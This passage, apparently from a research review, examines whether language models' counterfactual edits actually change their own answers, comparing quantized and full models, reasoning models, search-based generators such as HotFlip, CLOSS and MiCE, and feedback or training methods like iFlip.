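Many people run quantized models, which store each parameter in fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16, to save memory. Quantization changes the parameters slightly, so it could affect the answers, the edits or both.

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with versions of themselves compressed with three common techniques. The models wrote counterfactuals for e-SNLI with its original three answers, AG News (sorting news items into four topics) and IMDb film reviews. They picked out important words before editing. The table gives each model's flip rate at full precision, then the average over its compressed versions, calculated from the published results.

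| Model | e-SNLI, full | e-SNLI, compressed | AG News, full | AG News, compressed | IMDb, full | IMDb, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 67% | 35% | 36% | 88% | 87% |
| Qwen 14B | 67% | 66% | 38% | 38% | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen 32B | 64% | 64% | 31% | 36% | 90% | 86% |
| Qwen 72B | 61% | 62% | 29% | 27% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 8B | 66% | 66% | 49% | 55% | 85% | 84% |
| Llama 70B | 65% | 65% | 49% | 49% | 89% | 86% |

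Compression did little harm on average. Wang and colleagues report a mean fall of 1.5% and say that smaller models lost more. But Qwen 72B had the largest fall on the film reviews, and on AG News the compressed versions of Llama 8B changed their answers more often than the original did. No technique was best in every case, so Wang and colleagues advise testing explanations for each intended use. An edit that works on the full model also may not work on the compressed one, which has its own decision boundary.

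In the full-precision results, which are more relevant to the effect of size, Qwen's flip rate rose by 6 points on film reviews between 7B and 72B but fell by 4 points on e-SNLI and 7 on AG News. Kalyvas and colleagues, who also had Qwen models pick out the important words first, found that the flip rate on e-SNLI rose from 85% to 92% over the same range. They had merged e-SNLI's three answers into two, and this or the wording of the prompts may explain the difference.

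Llama 70B made smaller edits than Llama 8B. Both changed their answer on 49% of news items, but the 8B model made 1.54 changes for every word of the original and the 70B model made 0.40. On film reviews, the 8B model made 0.67 and the 70B model made 0.21. In the study of ten models, Llama's closeness on reviews also rose from 0.70 at 8B to 0.88 at 70B, while its flip rate hardly changed. Beyond the smallest sizes, a larger model may therefore get a similar number of flips from smaller edits, at least on reviews and news.

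Such differences may not show in the flip rates of the compressed models either. On IMDb, the compression technique GPTQ gave flip rates of exactly 90% for the three larger Qwen models at both 4 and 8 bits. Those edits made as many changes as the original reviews had words, so the models had in effect written new reviews.

Readers did not trust counterfactuals more when they came from models with higher flip rates. In a study with 48 participants, e-SNLI counterfactuals from the full-precision Qwen 72B scored 4.3 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.9 for Qwen 7B and 3.5 for Qwen 32B, even though the 72B model had the lowest flip rate of the three. Compressed versions of the 72B model scored between 2.9 and 3.4, although their edits changed the answer just as often. The study was small, with 30 items and at least two ratings for each explanation, but it provides no evidence that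 people can tell whether an edit works by reading it.

### Reasoning models on the tables

Ability seems to have a different effect in tests where the smallest edit is known. This table shows each model's validity under the minimal prompt in the experiments of Mayne and colleagues, next to its score on the separate test of picking the nearest of four houses.

| Model | Reasons before replying | Nearest house picked | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
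|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | no | 58% | 50% | 15% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 72% | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | no | 71% | 67% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 72% | 52% | 19% | 19% |
| R1 distillation 32B | yes | 99% | 11% | 13% | 34% |
| R1 distillation 70B | yes | 100% | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| o3 | yes | 100% | 50% | 40% | 32% |

A different model led each table. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far ahead on income but second from last on heart disease. The 32B distillation was first on heart disease and second from last on the other two. Gemma 27B beat Llama 70B, a model more than twice its size, on all three. The developers of o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 have not published their sizes, so this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of size itself.

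Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between general ability and performance on this task, and no apparent benefit from reasoning. The validity results fit this conclusion, with o3's 40% on house prices as the main exception. The conclusion is slightly too strong for exact match, where the three reasoning models took the top three places on house prices and heart disease, though third place on house prices beat fourth by 11.6% to 11.2%. But on income, the two distillations came last, at about 4%.

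The fairest test of the effect of reasoning compares Llama 3.3 70B with the 70B distillation, a Llama model of the same size trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. That training raised the model's score for picking the nearest house from 72% to nearly 100%. Validity rose from 10% to 21% on house prices, stayed the same on heart disease and fell from 15% to 10% on income. Under the unconstrained prompt, Llama's edits always worked, while the distillation's worked in 78% to 93% of cases, depending on the table.

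Results on free text are no more favorable to reasoning. In tests by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the 32B distillation's validity averaged 60% over the six tasks, compared with 67% for Mistral 24B and 65% for Gemma 27B. However, it matched or beat each of them on some tasks. The models also differ in ways other than reasoning.

### Why skill with distances did not carry over

Measuring distances well helps a model rank candidate edits, but not predict how it would answer after each edit. In the earlier example of the 3,000 sq ft house, a model that measures perfectly might propose 3,500 sq ft without changing its answer, while one that measures badly might propose 6,000 and succeed in changing it.

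The income results fit this explanation. The two distillations had the lowest validity of the seven models and the lowest mean excess distance, at 0.011 and 0.012. They seem to have made very small changes that worked only when the original row was close to the boundary. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity, at 67%, but its valid edits overshot by 0.020 on average. Only 21% of its edits were minimal, compared with 31% for both Gemma and GPT-4.1. Some of its success therefore came from making larger changes.

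Accurate measurement should at least help a model avoid valid edits that are larger than necessary. Averaged over the three tables, about 58% of the reasoning models' valid edits were minimal, compared with 51% for the other models, which is a small sign of this effect.

Longer reasoning could still help if the model used it to predict its own answers, but the 70B distilled model did so only when told to, and its predictions were often wrong.

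### Reversing a text and locating a threshold

Results from two closely related Llama models show that success depends heavily on the task. Llama 3.1 70B's minimal edits changed its answer on more than 80% of film reviews and sentence pairs, whereas Llama 3.3 70B's did so on 10% to 25% of rows, depending on the table. A minimal edit to a row must stop just past a threshold, which leaves none of the margin for error that reversing a review allows.

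Suppose a model scores reviews from −10 to +10 and calls those above 0 positive. A review at −6 must rise by just over 6 to become positive. If the model turns every complaint into equally strong praise, the score should rise by 12, to +6, so the edit will work even if its true effect is only a little more than half of that. But an edit intended to bring the score just above 0 will fail if the model overestimates its effect even slightly.

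Larger models are plausibly better at the skills needed to reverse the sentiment of a review. The model has to find the judgements in a long text, replace them with fitting opposites, return the whole text in the requested form and classify the result sensibly. A 1B model may fail at any of these steps, while an 8B model can already do most of them. These skills do not help a model locate a numerical threshold.

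The unconstrained edits to the tables support this account. When models could reverse everything, all except the two distillations had validity above 99% on every table, and Gemma 27B did as well as o3. The mathematics problems, which require one particular number, also support it, since even Llama 70B rarely produced a valid edit there.

The free-text studies therefore show that larger models' edits more often change their answers, sometimes with fewer changes to the text, but not that larger models better predict where their answers change. Researchers could undo parts of the valid edits from a small and a large model to see which model's edits contain fewer unnecessary changes.

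### How far the results reach

The two newest studies of size and precision are from 2026, but the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in them came out in 2024. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it measures how much explanations help others predict a model's answers, not whether edits work.

Explanations improved steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to improve with size in Gemma 3. The proprietary models showed no clear trend, and additional reasoning brought limited gains. The study also measured the share of highly misleading explanations, after which all five predicting models were wrong. This share fell from 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 7.4% for Qwen 3 32B. GPT-5.2 (7.7%) was hardly better than the much smaller GPT-5 nano (8.4%), and Gemini 3 Pro (7.8%) did worse than Gemini 3 Flash (5.8%). The study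 suggests that size matters up to a modest threshold, after which the relationship breaks down. The flip rates on film reviews show a similar pattern.

Nobody appears to have published a test where the smallest edit is known on models released in 2026. The newest models tested for minimality are o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all from the first half of 2025, so the results do not settle how current models perform. The lead o3 had on house prices is a reason to expect some improvement from newer reasoning models, but it is one model's result on one table, and o3 did no better than Gemma 27B on heart disease.

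## Comparison with generators that search for the edit

A model that writes a single edit on request gets no feedback on whether the edit works. A search-based generator tests each candidate edit on the model being explained and uses the answer to choose the next edit. On the house-price table, a short program with no built-in knowledge of houses could use this method to find boundaries that o3 usually missed.

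### Halving the interval

Take the earlier example of a 3,000 sq ft house that the model prices below $1,500,000. Suppose that only the area may change, that the answer switches at most once as the area grows, and that at least one larger area in the table gets the answer "above". There are 14 larger areas, from 3,500 to 10,000 sq ft in steps of 500. The program submits the house with an area near the middle of this range. If the answer is "above", the smallest area that works is either this one or a smaller one. If the answer is "below", it must be larger. These are the queries when the switch comes at 5,000 sq ft:

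| Query | Area submitted | Model's answer | Where the smallest working area must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,500 | above | 3,500 to 6,500 |
| 2 | 5,000 | above | 3,500 to 5,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | below | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| 4 | 4,500 | below | 5,000 |

Each query removes about half of the possibilities, so a search over $n$ areas takes at most $\log_2 n$ queries, rounded up. For the smallest house in the table, there are 19 larger areas to search, so five queries are always enough.

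This search ignores the other features. That doesn't affect the result here, because any change to the rooms or floors would be a larger edit than the one to 5,000 sq ft. If the switch came at 6,000 sq ft, the distance would be 0.079, and the program would also have to try adding a bedroom, because that edit has a distance of only 0.0625. To cover every case, the program could repeat the search for each of the 80 combinations of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That would take up to 400 queries, compared with 1,600 for the whole table.

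The assumption of a single switch matters more. Suppose the model also answered "above" at 3,500 sq ft, but "below" at 4,000 and 4,500. The program would make the same four queries and return 5,000. That edit would still be valid, because the program had checked it, but it would no longer be minimal. The practical methods below also check that an edit works but rely on assumptions or shortcuts to keep it small.

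### Wachter's objective

To change several features at once, Wachter and colleagues turned the problem into one that standard optimisation software can solve:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f(x')$ is a numerical score, such as a predicted grade, and $y'$ is the target score. The first term penalises an edit for missing the target, the second penalises it for moving away from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An optimiser adjusts the input while the network's weights stay fixed at their trained values. It finds the best edit for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

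For an invented example, let the score equal the value of a single feature, with an original value of 0, a target of 1 and a distance of $|x'|$. For any $\lambda$ above one half, the best edit is

$$x' = 1 - \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

This gives 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 1, 0.95 when it is 10, and 0.995 when it is 100. With a small $\lambda$, the optimiser stops well short of the target because moving is penalised more heavily than missing the target. Language models given the minimal prompt also tended to stop short, but the optimiser measures the remaining gap at every step and can keep going.

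The optimiser can get stuck at an edit that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start it from several random points and keep the best result. They favour offering more than one explanation, and the other results can serve as alternatives.

An unrestricted search can also return impossible inputs. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the first edits gave students values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the closer result. A language model is unlikely to make this mistake, because it has learned what ordinary records look like.

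### Searching through words

Text is harder to search because there is nothing halfway between "dull" and "engaging" for an optimiser to try. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to estimate which replacement would have the most effect. They developed the method to fool classifiers that read text character by character. If $J$ is the classifier's loss, which measures how far its output is from the correct label, the estimated effect of replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at a given position is

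$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One run of the classifier and one gradient calculation give this estimate for every possible replacement in the text. A beam search then combines replacements by keeping a fixed number of the most promising partly edited texts at each step and extending each one. Suppose the search keeps 10 texts and makes up to five replacements, and the text has 100 characters from an alphabet of 70. Testing every replacement exactly would take about 350,000 runs of the classifier. The gradient method needs about 50 runs and 50 gradient calculations.

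HotFlip does not consider whether the result reads naturally. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, addressed this with a method called CLOSS, which works in three steps:

1. It adjusts the classifier's internal numerical representation of the text towards the target answer, with a penalty on the size of the change. A language model turns the adjusted versions into 30 candidate replacements for each word.
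2. It tests random combinations of the candidates on the classifier. From the results it estimates each candidate's Shapley value, which here is the average amount that the candidate adds to a combination of other changes.
3. It runs a beam search that favours candidates with high Shapley values, and stops at the first text that gets the target answer.

Pope and Fern compared CLOSS with other methods on 1,000 short film reviews, averaging 57 words, and allowed each method to change at most 15% of a text. The table shows some of the results for a classifier based on BERT. BAE is an attack method that masks words and uses BERT to suggest replacements. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, GPT-2, predicts the edited text, so lower values suggest more natural writing.

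| Method | Failed to change the answer | Text changed | Perplexity | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.1% | 2.8% | 99 | 537 |
| HotFlip, tuned by Pope and Fern | 4.5% | 4.2% | 129 | 234 |
| BAE, standard | 67.5% | 4.0% | 136 | 138 |
| BAE, unconstrained | 25.1% | 4.9% | 141 | 494 |

CLOSS usually changed only one or two words per review, but it needed over 500 queries to find them. The Shapley values were important to its success. Without them, it failed on 11.6% of reviews and changed 5.1% of the text. Standard BAE failed so often partly because its rules preserve a text's meaning. An attacker needs such rules, but they exclude many of the edits that a counterfactual explanation requires.

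The small edits often changed one or two sentiment words while the rest of the review still supported the original answer. This suggested to Pope and Fern that a few such words could determine the classifier's decision. If a language model instead turns every complaint into praise, its edit can't show this, even when it works.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, used a trained editor instead of single-word replacements. They hid parts of texts and trained a language model, T5, to fill the gaps to match a given label. To explain an answer, MiCE hides the words with the largest gradients and has the editor fill the gaps for the target answer. It tests the results on the classifier, then hides less of the text if any worked and more if none did, again using the halving method to choose a share between 0% and 55%.

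In one example, a classifier predicted that Ann would travel by train, based on a letter in which her hosts promised to meet her at the train station. Given the target answer "on foot", MiCE changed the letter to say that the hosts would meet her "at your home on foot".

MiCE produced the target answer for all of the film reviews, with edits equivalent to changing 17% of the words. The figures were 99% and 26% for newsgroup posts, and 92% and 33% for reading-comprehension questions. When Ross and colleagues replaced the trained editor with the ordinary version of T5, the method still succeeded on 99.5% of the reviews, but the edits grew to 36% of the words. The search could therefore find working edits without the trained editor, but training made the edits smaller.

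Every method in this group can fail, but the user finds out when it does. CLOSS, for example, returns no edit if it exhausts its search without changing the answer. When a language model writes an edit on request, nothing in the output tells the user if the edit fails to change the answer.

### Writing first and checking afterwards

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates edits without using a classifier, and the user then selects the ones that suit a particular purpose. It is a GPT-2 model trained on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences, labelled by the kind of change, such as negation, deletion or a different quantity. Given "It is great for kids", it can produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is scary for kids".

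Edits that leave the answer unchanged can also be informative. If a sentiment classifier still outputs "positive" when "great" is changed to "scary", the edit has exposed a mistake. A search that keeps only edits that change the answer would discard this one.

To explain a particular classifier with Polyjuice, someone has to run Polyjuice's edits through that classifier and keep those that change its answer. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions how well such edits reflect the classifier, which only filters them.

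Self-generated counterfactuals and unfiltered Polyjuice edits are both written without any answers from the classifier. If a language model cannot predict its own answers, its only advantage over Polyjuice is that it usually writes better.

### Prompted models against earlier methods

By 2024, researchers had begun to compare these methods with general-purpose language models given only a written request. The results cover models of that time, and GPT-4o was among the newest.

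Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called FIZLE in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*. They told a language model which label a classifier had given a text and asked for minimal changes that would produce a different label. In the "naive" version, the model wrote the edit directly. In the "guided" version, it first listed the words that had caused the label, then changed as few of them as possible. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. The table gives some results for film reviews (IMDB) and for sentence pairs with three possible labels (SNLI).

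| Generator | Flip rate, IMDB | Edit distance, IMDB | Flip rate, SNLI | Edit distance, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 79.6% | 0.04 | 74.4% | 0.05 |
| Polyjuice | 96.9% | 0.88 | 95.8% | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5, guided | 78.5% | 0.13 | 32.5% | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, naive | 59.2% | 0.24 | 56.4% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, guided | 97.2% | 0.14 | 73.6% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4, naive | 99.6% | 0.23 | 78.0% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini, naive | 100.0% | 0.64 | 51.4% | 0.28 |

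On film reviews, Polyjuice changed the answer almost every time but kept very little of the original text. GPT-3.5 kept most of the text but often failed to change the answer. Guided GPT-4 did well on both measures. It changed more answers than BAE without consulting the classifier, as BAE does. However, GPT-4's edits were over three times as large as BAE's. If Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept BAE's rules for preserving meaning, their comparison understates what a search can do.

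On sentence pairs, both versions of GPT-4 changed about as many answers as BAE, again with edits about three times as large. Listing the important words first reduced GPT-3.5's flip rate on these pairs from 56% to 32%, but raised it on film reviews. It slightly lowered GPT-4's flip rate on both tasks.

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, included methods with access to the classifier's gradients. They ran five methods with a BERT classifier on 1,000 examples each from SST-2 (the film review sentences described earlier) and QNLI (where the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). HotFlip and CLOSS could change at most 30% of a text. They ran FIZLE with GPT-4 Turbo.

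| Method | Validity, SST-2 | Similarity, SST-2 | Perplexity, SST-2 | Validity, QNLI | Similarity, QNLI | Perplexity, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

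CLOSS had the highest validity on both datasets. The methods in which a language model wrote the whole edit produced more natural text, with lower perplexity. The prompted model's validity was fairly close to that of CLOSS on film reviews but far lower on QNLI, at 26% to 42% compared with 99% for CLOSS.

McAleese and Keane suggest that on datasets like QNLI, a method without access to the classifier's gradients cannot always identify the words that affect the classifier's output. Pope and Fern's findings help explain why. Classifiers trained on QNLI seemed to rely heavily on words that the question and the sentence share, and changing a few of these words was often enough to make the classifier label the sentence as not answering the question. A language model that edits for meaning might remove the real answer but leave the shared words in place, and the classifier's label would then stay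 the same even though the sentence no longer answered the question.

*CEval* (2024) found a similar division when it compared MiCE and two other specialised methods with simple prompts to Llama 2. No method was best on every measure. The methods that did best on counterfactual measures often produced worse text, while Llama 2 wrote well but struggled on those measures.

In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) studied language models as both writers and judges of edits. They found that GPT-4's scores for counterfactuals correlated well with automatic measures. As with the independent judges discussed earlier, these scores cannot replace the answer of the classifier being explained.

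### The same method with a different judge

Polyjuice's flip rate on IMDB film reviews was 97% in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study but only 37% in *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023). One study used DistilBERT to judge whether the label had flipped and the other used RoBERTa, both relatives of BERT. The edits also differed greatly in size, with an average edit distance of 0.88 in the first study and 0.45 in *CREST*. A flip rate therefore reflects the method's settings and the classifier as well as the method itself.

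The measured validity of MiCE's edits also depends on which classifier judges them. Ross and colleagues used the classifier that had guided the search and reported success on every film review. Treviso and colleagues used a separate classifier and found a validity of 72%. They had also replaced the classifier that guides MiCE and turned off a filter for invalid edits, so the change of judge does not explain the whole difference. Some drop is still to be expected, because a small edit takes the text just past one classifier's boundary, and another classifier's boundary may be further away.

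Larger edits carried over better. When Treviso and colleagues had MiCE hide a fixed 50% of each review instead of searching for a smaller share, validity rose to 83% and edit distance from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that strict minimality lowers quality. That conclusion suits edits meant as training data, which is one of their purposes, but it doesn't show that small edits explain a given classifier badly.

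### Editing skill and self-knowledge

In the studies by Bhattacharjee and colleagues and by McAleese and Keane, the prompted models were explaining a separate classifier, so these comparisons test how well a language model can edit text and guess how another system will respond, not whether it can predict its own answers.

More recently, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*. They asked Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to write edits in six languages that would change the answers of a multilingual BERT classifier. Their prompt, taken from Nguyen and colleagues, tells the model to identify influential words, choose replacements that fit the target and then substitute them. On English texts with seven possible topics, the flip rates were 92%, 88% and 87% respectively, so the smallest model did best. On English sentence pairs,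 they were 45%, 43% and 51%.

The last figure is far below Llama 70B's result on a similar task with its own answers. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that 87% of Llama's edits to sentence pairs produced the target answer, a stricter requirement than changing the answer at all. Llama may be better at predicting its own answers than BERT's, but the gap could also come from the studies' different prompts, or from a large model interpreting the edited sentences as their writer intended more often than a small classifier does. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving Llama's edits to another large model. If that model also gave the target answer 87% of the time, self-knowledge would not be needed to explain Llama's success.

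A direct comparison would ask a language model for an edit and have a search-based generator look for an edit to the same input by querying the same model. None of the comparisons above did this. For small tables, the records of every answer already show what a perfect search would find. Ordinary text has no such records, so the model's edits would have to be judged against the ones the search found.

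The comparison should also report the number of queries. CLOSS made over 500 to a classifier with about 110 million parameters. Making as many to a model hundreds of times larger would take a lot of compute for one explanation. CLOSS also needs gradients, which companies generally do not provide for their proprietary models. A language model could still propose candidate edits for a search that uses only the answers. The repeated sampling that Randl and colleagues recommend is a simple version of this search. Having the model revise its edit after each failure would make the search more directed.

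### Whether the smallest edit is the right goal

Search methods can also make edits too small to be useful. One news item in the HotFlip experiments reports that the South African township of Soweto is marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier put it under world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's answer to science and technology, with 95% confidence. The edit is valid and changes only one character, but it gives a reader no sensible reason for the first answer. People sorted such altered items by topic with a median accuracy of 86%, compared with 87% for the originals.

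Edits that replace whole words can be equally odd. In another example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a negative film review made the classifier get its sentiment wrong.

Wachter and colleagues write that, under a suitable measure of distance, the smallest change that fools a classifier is a counterfactual "by a different name". Methods for fooling image classifiers usually make tiny changes to many pixels, but a useful explanation changes a few things that a person can understand.

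In the data that Treviso and colleagues used, people writing counterfactuals by hand made smaller edits to film reviews than MiCE, which searches for small edits (an average distance of 0.14 compared with 0.20), but larger edits to sentence pairs (0.42 compared with 0.35). The separate classifier gave the intended answer for 93% of the handwritten reviews and 94% of the handwritten sentence pairs, compared with 72% and 76% for MiCE. People seem to change what matters to the meaning, which takes a few words in a long review but a large part of a short sentence.

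The Soweto example is a stronger objection to the choice of allowed edits than to minimality itself. If only real words were allowed, "mooP" would not be a candidate, and the smallest remaining edit might be informative. "Terrific" would still be allowed, but in that case the classifier is at fault. A developer would want to know about that fault, even if the review's author would not find the edit a satisfying explanation.

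Measuring minimality is also useful even if the smallest edit is not the best explanation. If a model is asked for the smallest change in area and proposes 10,000 sq ft when 5,000 would do, the excess distance shows that it has misjudged where its answer changes. A homeowner might still prefer to hear about a larger change, such as an extension with two more bedrooms. That is a reason to ask the model a different question, but its answer to the original question is still wrong.

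This defence works only if the model knows which edits are allowed and how the researchers will measure distance, as it did under the minimal prompt for the tables. If a model replaces "dull" with "engaging" in free text, the fact that a misspelling would also have changed its answer does not show that it misjudged its boundary. To measure excess distance fairly in free text, researchers would first have to tell the model what counts as an edit, for example by allowing it to replace only whole words from a fixed list.

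## Improving the edits through feedback and training

Researchers have tried to fix edits that fail to produce the target answer by telling the editor how each attempt turned out and letting it try again, or by training it to make a better first attempt.

### Revising an edit until it works

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, introduced a method called iFlip, which works as follows:

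1. The classifier answers the original text, and the researchers choose a different target answer.
2. A language model writes an edit.
3. The classifier answers the edited text. If it gives the target answer, the process stops and returns the edit.
4. Otherwise, the language model receives its failed edit with some feedback and writes a new version. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until an edit works or the model has made five revisions.

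The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its answer, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier (estimated with SHAP or one of three similar techniques), or written advice that the language model produces by criticising its own edit. Another version combines confidence, SHAP and written advice.

OLMo 2 7B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits, but the model being explained was BERT or RoBERTa, which classified them, so none of these edits is a self-explanation.

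Wang and colleagues compared iFlip with three other methods. In FIZLE, used here in the "naive" version described earlier, a language model makes a single edit. In CGG, the model also makes a single edit, but it is given the quarter of the words that most influenced the classifier. In Causal What-Ifs, the model reflects on its edit and revises it without outside feedback. The table gives flip rates for Llama 70B's edits with BERT as the classifier, with the similarity in meaning between the original and edited texts in brackets.

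| Method | Film reviews | News items | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4% (0.87) | 41.6% (0.71) | 40.2% (0.90) | 53.4% (0.93) |
| CGG | 88.7% (0.87) | 52.6% (0.69) | 30.7% (0.85) | 27.1% (0.94) |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% (0.79) | 63.6% (0.46) | 37.2% (0.82) | 42.0% (0.90) |
| iFlip, written advice | 99.6% (0.90) | 90.0% (0.53) | 56.6% (0.82) | 68.0% (0.86) |
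| iFlip, combined | 100.0% (0.90) | 97.5% (0.46) | 59.2% (0.86) | 60.2% (0.93) |

Averaged over all editors and tasks, iFlip's flip rate was 79% higher than the baselines' in relative terms, and its similarity was 5% lower. The similarity scores include failed edits, so FIZLE's 0.71 on news comes partly from edits that changed too little to work.

The content of the feedback mattered less than the chance to try again. The next table averages OLMo's flip rates over the four columns above.

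| What OLMo received after a failed edit | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| no second attempt (FIZLE) | 40% |
| no feedback, only another attempt | 75% |
| random words presented as important | 80% |
| important words according to SHAP | 78% |
| written advice | 78% |
| the classifier's confidence | 81% |

Random words did better on average than the words chosen by any of the four techniques. These results come from one small editor, and differences of a few points may be noise. The jump from 40% to 75% has more than one cause. On film reviews, iFlip gained mainly from a better first request. OLMo needed only 0.13 revisions per review on average, so most of its first edits must have worked, whereas FIZLE's single edits worked on 58.5% of reviews. The gain on SNLI came mainly from the revisions, since fewer than 30% of first edits to the first sentence worked.

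The advantage on SNLI also depended on the classifier. With RoBERTa in place of BERT, FIZLE's flip rates for Llama's edits were 75.9% and 82.1%, slightly above the 73.0% and 81.5% for iFlip with written advice. One possible reason is that iFlip's edits target a particular answer, while the flip rate counts any change of answer.

### Checking an edit and knowing its effect

When Wang and colleagues removed the rule that ends the process as soon as an edit changes the classifier's answer, OLMo kept revising edits that already worked and often broke them. With the classifier's confidence as feedback, OLMo's flip rate fell from 96% to 68% on film reviews and from 66% to 34% on the first sentences of SNLI pairs.

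An editor needs very little knowledge to succeed in such a loop. For the patient with a blood pressure of 135 and the invented boundary of 125, suppose a program picks a whole number from 80 to 134 at random, submits the record with that pressure, and tries again until the model answers "low risk". Each pick has a 46 in 55 chance of working, so the first six picks would all fail in only about 2 of 100,000 runs. The program almost always returns a valid edit, although it contains no information about blood pressure or the model.

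When a model revises edits to its own input after seeing test results, its final success rate is not evidence that it can predict its own behavior. The same is true of the repeated sampling that Randl and colleagues recommend. The model's first attempts can be evidence, because it makes them before any test. (In the six-step prompt described earlier, the model had to forecast the test result instead of seeing it, and validity hardly rose.) A user who only wants a true statement about the model can ignore this distinction, since an edit that passes the test is valid however the editor found it.

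### Training on edits of exactly one word

Training is meant to improve that first attempt. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2. The tasks were to classify tweets as positive or negative (Sentiment140), judge SNLI sentence pairs, and sort news titles into four topics (AG News).

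To build training examples, they replaced each word of the input in turn with a marker for a missing word and measured how much less likely the model's answer became:

$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to the original input $x$, and $x_{-w}$ is the input without the word $w$. They took the word with the largest $I(w)$ and asked Tulu to replace it with one that suited the model's second most likely answer. For instance, suppose the model rates "I hate waking up early" as negative with probability 0.95. If the probability falls to 0.55 without "hate" and to 0.93 without "early", then "hate" has the larger influence, at 0.40. Replacing it with "love" gives the training example "I love waking up early".

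For each task, Doi and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 such edits, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original training to keep it from forgetting other skills. They then asked it for one-word edits to about 5,000 new inputs and classified the results in separate sessions.

They fixed the number of changed words because a model can raise its flip rate by rewriting more of the text. If one model changes one word and another changes ten, the second may have a higher flip rate without having chosen its words better. Limiting edits to one word also ensures that every valid edit is minimal when distance is counted in words, because the only smaller edit is no edit.

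Doi and colleagues excluded replies that changed more than one word or broke other rules, such as the ban on writing the answer into the text. The table gives their results for the 13B model. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of all inputs for which the model wrote an edit that obeyed the rules and changed its answer.

| Task | Training | Flip rate | Replies that obeyed the rules | Working one-word edits, share of all inputs |
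|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 | before | 30% | 21% | 6% |
| Sentiment140 | after | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| SNLI | before | 24% | 11% | 3% |
| SNLI | after | 19% | 98% | 19% |
| AG News | before | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| AG News | after | 42% | 97% | 41% |

Before training, most replies broke the rules, so the flip rates from that stage cover only a minority of the inputs. On SNLI, the flip rate fell from 24% of 536 edits before training to 19% of 4,874 after, but the 536 may have been for easier sentences. On every task, the model produced working one-word edits for a far larger share of all inputs after training, partly because it had learned to follow the instructions. The 7B model's flip rates rose from 17% to 24% on Sentiment140, from 8% to 17% on SNLI and from 9% to 25% on AG News.

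The training examples were unreliable. In a sample of 1,000 from Sentiment140, only 43.5% of the examples built for the 13B model changed its answer, and Doi and colleagues did not remove the rest. After training, 60% of the 13B model's edits changed its answer, but only 24% of the 7B model's edits did, compared with 33% of its training examples. Training only on edits that changed the model's answer might therefore help.

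Training also changed how the models classified. The 13B model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 81% to 70% after it was trained to write counterfactuals for that task. A change in the flip rate can therefore come from better edits or from a shifted decision boundary. Researchers could separate the two by having the original model classify the trained model's edits.

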